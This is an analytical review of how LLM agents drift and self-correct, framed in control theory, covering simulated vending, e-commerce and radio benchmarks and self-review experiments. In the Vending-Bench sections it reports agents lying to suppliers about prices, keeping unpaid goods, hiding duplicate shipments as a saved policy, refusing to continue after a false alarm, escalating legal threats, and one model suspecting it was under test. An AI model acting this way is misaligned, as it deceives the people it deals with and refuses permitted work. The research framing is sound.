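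Kruthof's turn-by-turn scores show that two measures of the same run can differ on whether an agent keeps drifting from its target. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's adherence to its constraints fell at turn 2 and then levelled off. The complexity of its proposals also jumped at turn 2, but it kept rising through turn 5.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) varied the length of exposure. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged items such as code samples after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by the same amount after 5 turns as after 50. This suggests that the share of one-sided answers matters more than their number. But the experiment fixed that share at 90%, which removed the feedback loop. In an agent running freely, each shifted verdict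 would change the share that the model sees next.

Eight turns are too few to show whether divergence is settling or growing slowly. A loop with a gain of 0.98 covers 15% of the distance to its equilibrium in that time, and its path looks almost straight. With the scatter reported for Llama 3.1 70B, a trend fitted to eight turns also has a standard error of about 0.66 per turn, so a real rise of 0.5 per turn would usually go undetected, even though it would add 50 to the divergence over 100 turns. With 50 turns and independent noise, the standard error would fall to 0.04.

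A better experiment would start one group of agents with a clean history and another with a history that has already drifted, then give both the same tasks under the same pressure for several hundred steps. If there is a single equilibrium, drift should rise towards it in the clean group and fall towards it in the drifted group. If drift grows slowly without limit, it will keep rising in the clean group. If drift levels off at different heights in the two groups, the loop has more than one stable level. The experiment should measure drift with a fixed rule that a program can check, such as whether the agent asked before spending more than £200. Some runs in each group should get a reminder at every step and others filler of the same length, as in Serval's ledger test, to separate the effect of the reminder from that of the extra text.

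Menon and colleagues have already run a short version of this experiment. Qwen3-235B's goal drift stayed near zero for 30 steps from a clean start, but well above zero for ten steps when the model continued from GPT-4o-mini's history. Drift may have two stable levels, or the higher drift may have been falling back toward zero very slowly.

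## What long runs show: simulated businesses, radio stations and growing codebases

Ten steps are too few to distinguish permanent drift from a slow recovery, and most of the experiments so far stopped within a few hundred. Simulated businesses run for thousands of steps. The agent buys and sells goods, pays its bills and reads the results, so an early mistake has months of simulated time to fade, persist or grow. These runs are less controlled, because researchers don't plant the errors and many things change at once. A long run can therefore suggest which idea from control theory applies, but can rarely isolate it.

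### A vending machine in 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had nine models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It looked up products, ordered them by email from simulated suppliers, and told a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Its context held only the last 30,000 tokens, but it could save as many notes as it liked. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens, and ended early if the agent missed the fee ten days in a row.

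Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, ahead of o3-mini at $907 and of a person who spent five hours on the task and reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and it sold nothing in at least one run. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days, and an average of such results doesn't describe any actual run. A serious fault can also fail to appear in five runs, because a model that derails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of completing all five without derailing.

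Many of the failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, although they could still arrive later that day. The agent told its helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods weren't in the storage room. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the error as a system failure. It misremembered the rules as ending the run after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and then noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account. It reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. From then on it refused every prompt to continue, and its last reply was empty.

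Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's notice. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages.

A delay of a few hours is a very small disturbance, so if the agent ends up writing to the FBI, the loop has clearly failed to damp it. Haiku's emails suggest a loop gain above one, since each threat was harsher than the last. Self-conditioning could explain the escalation, because the agent's context was filling with its own threats, but the supplier's replies were also in the context and could have contributed. Replacing the earlier threats with polite enquiries and checking whether the next email was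 still as extreme would help separate the two effects. The o3-mini run ended in ordinary degeneration. None of these ideas explains the original mistake, which was a false belief about where the goods were.

### Observability and state estimation

A controller seldom measures everything it needs to know. Control engineers call a system observable if the record of measurements, together with the controller's own actions, is enough to work out the whole state. Suppose that s is the number of items in storage, q is the number on the way, and a share d of the goods on the way arrives each day. If nobody sells or orders anything in the meantime, then

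```
s(t+1) = s(t) + d · q(t)
q(t+1) = (1 − d) · q(t)
```

An agent can work out both s and q by counting the storage room on two successive days, but not from a single count. If d is 0.5 and storage rises by 20, there were 40 items on the way. An agent that tracks only shipping notices can learn q but not s, because the notices would be the same whether the storage room held no items or 500.

In a linear system, the state x is a list of n numbers, with x(t+1) = A·x(t) and measurements y(t) = C·x(t). Any such system is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. Counting storage gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, d), which are independent unless d is zero. Tracking shipments gives (0, 1) and (0, 1 − d), which aren't independent for any d.

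The vending agents had a tool for checking storage and an inbox that announced deliveries, so the location of the goods was observable. What failed was state estimation, the use of measurements to keep a running estimate of the state. A standard estimator predicts the next reading and then corrects itself:

```
estimate = prediction + L · (reading − prediction)
```

L is the weight given to each reading. If nothing else changes, each reading multiplies the error in the estimate by 1 − L. At L = 0 the readings don't change the estimate, so the error persists, like the one planted in Serval's ledger.

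Sonnet behaved roughly as if L were zero. The helper's error message was a reading that contradicted Sonnet's prediction, but Sonnet kept the prediction and treated the system as broken. Haiku instead gave its one reading full weight but never took another, so 77 days later its estimate was still a figure that had been correct on the first morning.

A wrong estimate can also stop the agent from measuring. Once Sonnet had concluded that the business no longer existed, it did not check the storage room, and the harness's prompt to continue contained no information about the stock, so the agent was running open-loop. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar state, in another case of slow escape. More than 800 messages after declaring its business dead, it reread an email and worked out from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then made some sales.

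Constant reminders of the true count worked in Serval's test. A vending agent whose harness put the true storage count in every message might also have avoided these tangents, but Backlund and Petersson didn't test this.

### Whether a full context caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down because their contexts filled up. For each model, they compared the average day on which the context reached its 30,000-token limit with the average day on which sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after the limit and o3-mini for 34. Across the nine models, the two dates had a correlation of only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input length can't be the sole cause.

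The long gaps are better evidence for this than the correlation, which rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's average and worst results are identical, so its figures may come from one run. Even the higher correlation wouldn't prove that full contexts cause failures, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day takes more days to do anything, including filling its context and failing.

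The paper's abstract goes further and says that the breakdowns don't seem to stem from memory limits. But the agents' context was a sliding window, so an agent that failed weeks after the window filled up may have lost information it needed. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini agents with larger windows did worse than those with smaller ones, which is evidence against forgetting as the cause, at least for that model. With five runs per setting and wide variation between runs, that result is suggestive at best.

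### A simulated year without decline

These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models do much better on longer runs. *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, which also made the original test, extends the simulation to a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers can now cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and the score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Andon Labs added three models in September 2026, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

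| Model | Average balance after a year, from $500 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

In the 2025 test, every model stopped selling, on average, before its run ended. According to Andon Labs, the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. Results also vary less. GPT-6 Astra's balance has a stated margin of about $1,100, or 7%.

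This is strong evidence against the idea that errors must build up until a long run fails. For half of all runs to get through 4,000 messages, the chance of an unrecoverable error has to be below about one in 5,800 per message. The simulation now deliberately includes late deliveries and failed suppliers, so the agents must be recovering from the kind of setback that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to contact the FBI. The models and the tools for notes and reminders changed at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement.

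The record balance has risen by about $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, a figure repeated in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, and GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of that.

A lower balance doesn't necessarily mean that an agent became incoherent. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th when Andon Labs tested it in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Throughout the simulated year it suspected that it was in a test, and it remembered details from the original paper, such as each product having a price elasticity. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners weren't real. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. The problem was again the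 agent's beliefs about its surroundings, but here they made it cautious rather than incoherent.

An agent can pursue its goal steadily and still act in ways its owner wouldn't want. Under the instructions, only the final balance counts, and the newest models pursue it by means that many owners would forbid. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had never paid for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule is useful for separating dishonesty from errors in state estimation. Neither model had drifted from its stated goal, but that goal left out things the owner would care about.

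### Eighteen models run online shops

In Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, so two runs differ partly because the suppliers behave differently. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this randomness. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and can run up to four online shops for a simulated year. Fixed rules decide what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. If the agent takes the same actions, it gets the same results.

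Eighteen models had five runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, averaging ¥1.43 million at the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5 came second with ¥805,000. Differences between runs of the same model come almost entirely from the model's random sampling, and some were large. Qwen3.7-Max ended one run with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average but went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its five runs.

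Runs that start together and end up so far apart aren't contracting. But some of this spread comes from the business itself, because profits buy more stock, which brings in more profit. The owner wants this feedback to have a gain above one. Capital that grows by 1% a day multiplies 38-fold in a year, while capital that grows by 0.5% a day multiplies only sixfold. A small, steady difference in skill or luck will therefore produce a large gap in final balances, so researchers measuring the agent's stability should compare its decisions, or at least its growth rates, instead of its wealth.

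Eighty of the 90 runs lasted the full year, even though the harness deleted the oldest 60,000 tokens whenever the context passed 120,000, which happened about 17 times per run. If losing old text usually caused a breakdown, many runs should have collapsed late in the year. Growth slowed after the first quarter but then levelled off.

The agents seem to have learned little from experience, however. Fan and colleagues compared the price of each of 8,647 repeat orders for the same item from the same honest supplier with the lowest price the agent had paid so far. They then repeated the comparison with the agent's own prices in random order. An agent that learns to bargain should do better than its shuffled prices. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash did, and the other 16 models paid more than chance would predict. The model with the best learning score comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba,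 which also made the benchmark. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers also took a larger share of the deals late in the year than early on.

Stability theory does little to explain this failure. The loops kept running, and most made money, but information the agents had received didn't change their later decisions. One reason may be that old messages were deleted from the context, along with any prices they contained. The agents could have saved a price in one of 20 permanent notes, but only 2.1% of all tool calls involved the notes. About a third of their searches for products and suppliers repeated an earlier search from the same run.

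Some of the information was also hard to obtain. When a supplier sends defective goods, customers return them, but no message identifies the supplier, so the agent has to compare the returns with its purchase records. Of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice.

The bankruptcy rule raises a similar problem. A run ends when the bank balance is below zero on ten mornings in a row, and no tool reports how many have passed. Fan and colleagues write that an agent therefore can't count them. But the number is observable in the control-theoretic sense, because an agent could track it by checking and recording its balance every morning, which takes ten simulated minutes a day. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the agent could also have covered the shortfall by transferring money from its sales account.

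### Five models against a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with an ordinary controller in a simulation built from six months of real sales records. Five recent models ran 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse for 180 days. Orders take three days to arrive, and every visit to a machine costs money. The controller was a short program with access to no more information than the models had. It estimated demand from the last 30 days of sales, ordered enough to reach a target stock level and restocked each machine once a week.

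| Controller | Final net assets, thousand yuan, from 40 | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11% |
| Simple program | 211 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 46% |

All 15 model runs made a profit, and none broke down as the 2025 vending runs had. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. The program's results also varied far less than the models' did, even though it was tested on three patterns of customer demand and the models on only one. The program contains an explicit estimator and a fixed rule for acting on the estimate. Most of these models would have done better to write such a program and leave it to run.

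Shi and colleagues describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. How the state changes depends only on the current state and the agent's action, but the agent sees only part of that state. Here the agent can't see demand, and empty shelves make it harder to estimate, because a machine that sells out of 16 drinks records 16 sales whether customers wanted 16 or 60.

An agent that treats past sales as demand can keep cutting its stock until it has nothing left to sell. Suppose customers want 20 candles in an average week, and the shop agent always stocks as many as it sold the week before. After a slow week with 16 sales, it stocks 16. Even if customers want 25 the next week, it sells only 16 and stocks 16 again. Sales can never exceed stock, so the order can fall but never rise. The stock drifts towards zero even though every figure in the agent's records is correct.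 The remedy is to occasionally stock more than the estimate suggests, to learn the real demand.

This effect could partly explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines in AutoVend were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days. But Sonnet often had the missing products in its warehouse, so at least part of the problem was that it failed to send them out.

Assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning for all five models, and in 13 of the 15 runs. As Shi and colleagues point out, this comparison can't show whether the agents' decisions got worse, because the number of machines was fixed, the weather and holidays changed, and the agents had more stock to manage by the end.

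### Four radio stations

It is harder to tell when a radio station has drifted than when a business has, because no number like a business's balance shows how good the station's programmes are. In *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), Andon Labs reports giving four models the same instructions and a station each. The stations stayed on the air for months. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was running one called Thinking Frequencies, and GPT-5.5 was running another.

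The experiment ran only one station per model, so it can't show that what each station turned into is the attractor of its model. Runs of the same model often diverged even in Kaplanski's much simpler loops, and two stations run by the same model might well have developed different styles too. Without a second station for comparison, nobody can tell how much of a station's character comes from its model and how much from an early accident that the loop preserved.

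The models also changed during the experiment. A new model that takes over a station may inherit its predecessor's records and habits, as several models did when they continued GPT-4o-mini's trades. A style that persists after the change may therefore be copied from the old model, while a change in style may come from the new model's own tendencies or from anything else that happened that week. The stations, which broadcast publicly, also received real news and reactions from outside, which differed between stations and can't be replayed.

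A controlled version would run perhaps five copies of each model on identical recorded inputs, keep the models fixed, and swap the stations' histories halfway through. If a model had an attractor, its five stations should become alike and return to the same style after the swap. Until someone runs this experiment, the existing stations are best treated as a source of hypotheses, though they do show that an agent can keep a real service running for months.

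### Errors stored in warehouses, notes and code

Clearing an agent's context does not undo errors that have already changed its environment. In AutoVend, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of them had stopped selling. It ordered 80 more units of one such product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. A fresh context might have ended the repeat orders, but the agent would still have had a full warehouse to pay rent on. In E-Commerce Bench, one Qwen3.5-Plus agent filled four shops with stock in January, never managed to sell it and went bankrupt in May.

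Notes can preserve a bad decision in the same way. In Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy, so a later context would begin with the policy already in force. But an agent can easily fail to save a correction. On day 163 in AutoVend, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units. It saw the error and sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it tried the same four impossible deliveries and repaired them in the same way, again without addressing the cause.

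The problem is especially clear in code because a coding agent's output is also its working environment. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to write a program that adds up the day's orders. The agent puts the rule for reading prices in three places. A week later, the owner wants to accept euros, and a new agent with an empty context changes two of the three. The next agent finds two conflicting rules and adds a fourth piece of code to reconcile them. The mistakes must have passed from one agent to the next through the files, since none of the agents saw another's conversation.

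A fresh context can even make such errors harder to recognise. The first agent's conversation may have recorded that the triple rule was a shortcut, but the file contains only the rule. It looks to the next agent like a deliberate choice by someone who knew the program.

A simple model shows what matters over many versions:

```
flaws in the next version = (1 + g − r) · flaws now + n
```

Here n is the number of new flaws that each version would introduce even in a perfect program, g is the number of further flaws that each existing flaw causes, and r is the share of flaws that the agent repairs. The loop gain is 1 + g − r. With n = 1, g = 0.1 and no repairs, a program that starts out clean has about 16 flaws after ten versions, and the number grows faster with each version. If the agent repairs a fifth of the flaws each time, the gain is 0.9 and the number never exceeds 10. Clearing the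 context doesn't remove flaws already in the files, though it may lower n or g if the agent had been copying its own bad habits from the conversation.

Tests of single programming tasks can't measure this gain, because each task starts from code that somebody else wrote and ends after one change. SlopCodeBench (2026) suits this measurement because its coding agents extend their own code through successive specifications. It tracks erosion (decay in the code's structure) and verbosity (more code than the job needs).

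Both kinds of measure need a comparison with code that people maintain, since programs tend to become more complicated as they gain features, whoever writes them. The trend across versions is more informative than the level in any one version. Code can be twice as verbose as a human project and still be stable, if it stays at that level. Code that starts out cleaner but gets worse with every version will eventually be the bigger problem.

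The trend is also the right way to judge a prompt that asks for clean code. Suppose that such a prompt halves n and changes nothing else. In the example without repairs, the program then has 8 flaws after ten versions instead of 16, but because the gain is still 1.1, it reaches 16 just five versions later. A prompt that made the agent repair a fifth of the old flaws would reduce the number of flaws less in the first few versions but far more by the fiftieth.

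## Correction by tests and self-review: when another pass helps

If an agent repairs a fifth of a program's old flaws with every version, the flaws stop accumulating. An obvious way to do this is to have the agent review its work. Review is negative feedback, because the agent measures how far its output is from what it should be and then corrects the difference. But a reviewer that mistakes good work for bad introduces new errors. Suppose the shop agent checks 100 entries on its stock list, 90 of which are right. If it corrects 5 of the 10 wrong entries and breaks 6 of the 90 right ones, the list ends up with 11 wrong entries instead of 10.

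### The break-even ratio

Let A be the share of answers that are right before the review, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

```
change in accuracy = (1 − A) · f − A · s
```

and another pass helps only if

```
f / s > A / (1 − A)
```

The ratio has to exceed 1 at 50% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Since f can't exceed 1, a review that spoils more than 5.3% of right answers does more harm than good at 95% accuracy, even if it fixes every wrong one.

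*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) proposed this threshold as a rule for when to iterate, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derived it independently. For a pass that has already happened, the formula only describes the result. It becomes a prediction when f and s are measured on one set of tasks and applied to another, and that prediction can be inaccurate. In one of Reitich's tests on arithmetic problems, predicted accuracy was off by 0.8 percentage points on average when the new problems had the same mix of difficulty, and by 7.1 points when they were all of one difficulty.

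The largest set of measurements comes from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, who had 29 open models revise their answers without any new information. These five cases are on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations):

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Fixed (f) | Spoiled (s) | f/s | Ratio needed | Accuracy after |
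|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 12.0 | 2.0 | 77.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.5 | 6.1 | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | 92.2% |

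Phi-4-reasoning-plus was almost eleven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, but its accuracy still fell slightly. Many of its chains of thought hit a length limit, so these figures may not hold for unrestricted reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25 points in accuracy even though it made nearly a fifth of its right answers wrong. Its first attempts were unusually poor, so it had few right answers to lose, and a better first prompt might have raised accuracy as much as revision did. Across all models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

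### Lowering the spoil rate with a prompt

Liu and Meng treat the reviewing model as both controller and plant. They tested repeated self-correction on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and StrategyQA (questions that take several steps of everyday reasoning). Only three models avoided a loss: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and four others got worse. (That makes eight models, although the abstract counts seven.)

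Liu and Meng report that a spoil rate of about 0.5% separated the models that held steady from those that lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's gain shows that this cutoff isn't general. At a spoil rate of 0.5%, a model with 95% accuracy has to fix more than 9.5% of its errors to gain accuracy, while one with 60% accuracy has to fix only more than 0.75%. A single cutoff works only for models with similar accuracy and similar fix rates.

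Liu and Meng's prompt experiment is better evidence, because it changed the spoil rate directly. A prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first cut the spoil rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% spoil rate can lower the score by at most 2 points per pass, so the original loss must have built up over several passes. The prompt made little difference to models that already spoiled almost nothing. They conclude that prompting can prevent the harm, but that fixing more errors probably requires training.

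Zhang also found that five different review instructions all lowered the average accuracy of 11 models on BoolQ. A neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pressed the model to switch lowered it more. When OLMo-3-7B had to choose explicitly between keeping and changing each GSM8K answer, it kept them all, although only 40% were right. A reviewer can therefore have a spoil rate of zero simply by approving every answer.

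### Why later passes do less

If f and s stay the same on every pass, the correct/incorrect chain also describes repeated review. Accuracy moves towards f/(f + s), and each pass multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − f − s. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula of this form. With f = 0.3 and s = 0.05, accuracy settles at 86%. The first pass raises accuracy from 60% to 69%, and later passes gain less and less for the same compute. If a model starts at 95%, the first pass lowers its accuracy to 92%.

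If the rates f and s are constant and add up to less than 1, a review that helps at first will help less with each repetition but never lower accuracy. If they add up to more than 1, accuracy overshoots its resting value. For example, a model that changes its answer to a yes/no question at every review has f = s = 1, so its accuracy alternates forever between its starting value A and 1 − A. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a milder form of this behavior: models wavered between answers when asked to correct themselves.

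Because errors differ in difficulty, a review that helps at first can become harmful when repeated. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, 20 contain slips that each pass fixes half the time, and 20 rest on misunderstandings that the model never fixes. In each pass, the model also permanently replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. The number of right answers rises from 60 to 67 and then 69 in the first two passes. After that, the model loses more right answers than it gains because few slips are left to fix. The number falls to 68, then 66, and is back at 60 after six passes.

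Some evidence suggests that errors differ in this way. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repair their own programs, and found that whether they recovered depended overwhelmingly on the task. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became worse at recognising right answers the longer those answers stayed in the correction loop. This could be a selection effect, since the right answers that are easy to recognise leave the loop first. Either way, the spoil rate among the remaining answers rises.

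### CyberCorrect and its control terms

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) builds a complete correction loop around GPT-4 and describes it in terms of control theory. In each round, the model solves the problem five more times, rates its confidence in each step and checks whether each step follows from the one before. A weighted sum of these signals gives an error score from 0 to 1. The controller then prompts the model for a specific repair, such as redoing the arithmetic in step 3. If the score rises by more than 0.1, the system returns to the previous version. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

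Three measures describe how the loop behaves:

- the convergence rate is the share of tasks in which the error score changed by less than 0.05 in the last round;
- the overshoot rate is the share in which the score rose by more than 0.1 in any round;
- the oscillation rate is the share in which the answer changed and then changed back.

| Method | Accuracy | Convergence | Overshoot | Oscillation |
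|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | – | – | – |
| "Please reconsider" | 61.2% | 48.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Chain-of-verification (separate checking questions) | 73.6% | 71.4% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 81.2% | 8.2% | 3.6% |

Of the three measures, only oscillation means what a control engineer would expect. Overshoot normally means going past the target, but here it means that the model's own score for its answer got worse. The 22.7% for plain retries is the share of tasks in which this happened, though Wu and colleagues read it as nearly one correction in four making the output worse. The score isn't a check against the right answer, although it agreed fairly well with human ratings of severity (a correlation of 0.71). CyberCorrect's convergence rate is partly a result of its stopping rule, which ends the loop as soon as the score stops changing. Stopping early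 also leaves fewer chances to oscillate.

The CyberCorrect paper compares rollback to protection against integral windup, which happens when a controller keeps adding up an error while its actuator is already at its limit. CyberCorrect adds up nothing from round to round, so the comparison doesn't hold. Rollback is still a sensible rule, and removing it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Removing the error detector lowered it by 7.4 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from better error detection. Wu and colleagues call control theory a "design vocabulary" and offer no stability proofs. They also calculate no loop gain and make no prediction that the experiment could have refuted, so the control terms are mostly new names for the results. Liu and Meng's threshold is more useful because a developer can use measured rates to decide in advance whether to run another pass.

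CyberCorrect also uses more model calls per task than chain-of-verification, 14.7 compared with 6.2. A version that used only the agreement among repeated solutions reached 77.9% with 7.3 calls.

### Shared blind spots and outside checks

A model reviews its own answer with the same beliefs it used to write it, so it misses the errors those beliefs caused. Suppose these make up 40% of the shop agent's errors, and each review catches half of the others that remain. After five reviews, 42% of the original errors are still there. A test that catches 70% of all errors leaves 30% after one run, and running it again catches no more because it misses the same errors each time. If the test's blind spots are unrelated to the model's, the five reviews and the test together leave about 13%.

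Counting the stock on the shelf would have exposed the candle error, which rereading the list could not do. Compilers, test suites and sales records are useful in the same way because they don't depend on what the agent believes. Tests that the agent writes itself are less independent, because an agent that thinks one case arrived will write a test that expects one case.

An outside check also lowers the spoil rate, because the harness can leave alone any answer that passes. Reitich illustrates this with older results from Huang and co-authors, in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly. After it reviewed its own answers, 183 were right, so it must have spoiled at least eight. When the experimenters used the answer key to choose which answers it should revise, it spoiled none and ended with 195. For code, a good test suite can play much the same role as the answer key, which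 isn't available in normal use.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of work up to May 2024. They found no convincing case of prompted models correcting themselves on general tasks from their own feedback alone. Correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on a few tasks unusually suited to it. They also criticised studies that started from needlessly weak first answers or used the correct answers to guide revision.

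*S²R* (2025) reports that models often check an answer by solving the problem again, even when told not to. A model that misunderstands the problem in the same way both times will repeat its mistake. When Llama-3.1-8B checked its answers to a set of mathematics problems this way, it accepted 87% of the right ones but rejected only 67% of the wrong ones.

Whether a model corrects an error can depend on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 models for errors that they could correct in someone else's text but not in their own, and found an average blind spot rate of 64.5%. Appending the word "Wait" reduced that rate by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct their errors but didn't use it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) planted a wrong claim in the reasoning of models such as Qwen-72B and Llama-70B. The models pointed out the error more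 often when a label attributed the same claim to an outside source. The study used only tasks where the models had already missed the planted error, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary tasks.

An independent signal can also make a model's answers worse. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions from Mistral, a weaker model on these arithmetic problems. Llama fixed 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, it fixed 263 answers and spoiled 10. In another test, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when it also received material from Mistral.

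### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models already check and revise while they think, so their first visible answer has been through several passes. An additional review is harder to justify because these models are already highly accurate, which raises the break-even ratio, and because the remaining errors are the ones that earlier checking missed.

Among older general-purpose models, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) found that one with 66% accuracy fixed 26.8% of its errors, while one with 94% accuracy fixed only 16.7%. At those rates, another pass would lower overall accuracy if the weaker model changed more than 13.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, or if the stronger model changed more than 1.1%.

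*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie et al.) likewise reports that reasoning models gained little from added correction methods and took much longer, though its example, DeepSeek-V3, is usually classed as a general model. But reasoning models do sometimes benefit, as o3-mini did in Liu and Meng's tests and the DeepSeek distillation did in Zhang's. Schweim and Ahmad (2026) ran ten models on chains of checkable tasks in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from errors most often. Recovery and chain length were only partly correlated, so a model's ability to recover can't be judged from its accuracy alone.

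### An internal sensor

Review would be more useful if the agent could identify which answers needed it. The break-even ratio applies to any group of answers, so if a sensor separated answers with a 60% chance of being right from those with a 95% chance, the agent could review only the doubtful ones.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for such a sensor in the model's own token probabilities. At each token they computed

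```
Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ
```

where D measures how much the probabilities differ from those at the previous token, and H is their entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The highest value in an answer is its instability. On 300 GSM8K problems, a wrong answer had a higher peak than a right one 68% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 66 to 74% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B. A coin toss would give 50%.

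D alone scored only about 52% on Llama, although the name implies that sudden changes reveal the error. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words, so the probabilities change a lot even when nothing is wrong. Most of the signal seems to come from H, which is ordinary uncertainty. The timing of the peak may also help. In 100 answers by Llama-3.2-1B, 46% of those with an early peak were right, compared with 14% of those with a late peak, but only 14 answers had a late peak, and just two of those were right.

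This sensor takes little compute as a control signal, but it also misses errors that the model makes with confidence. On ReClor, a logical reasoning test where such errors dominated, higher instability tended to go with right answers.

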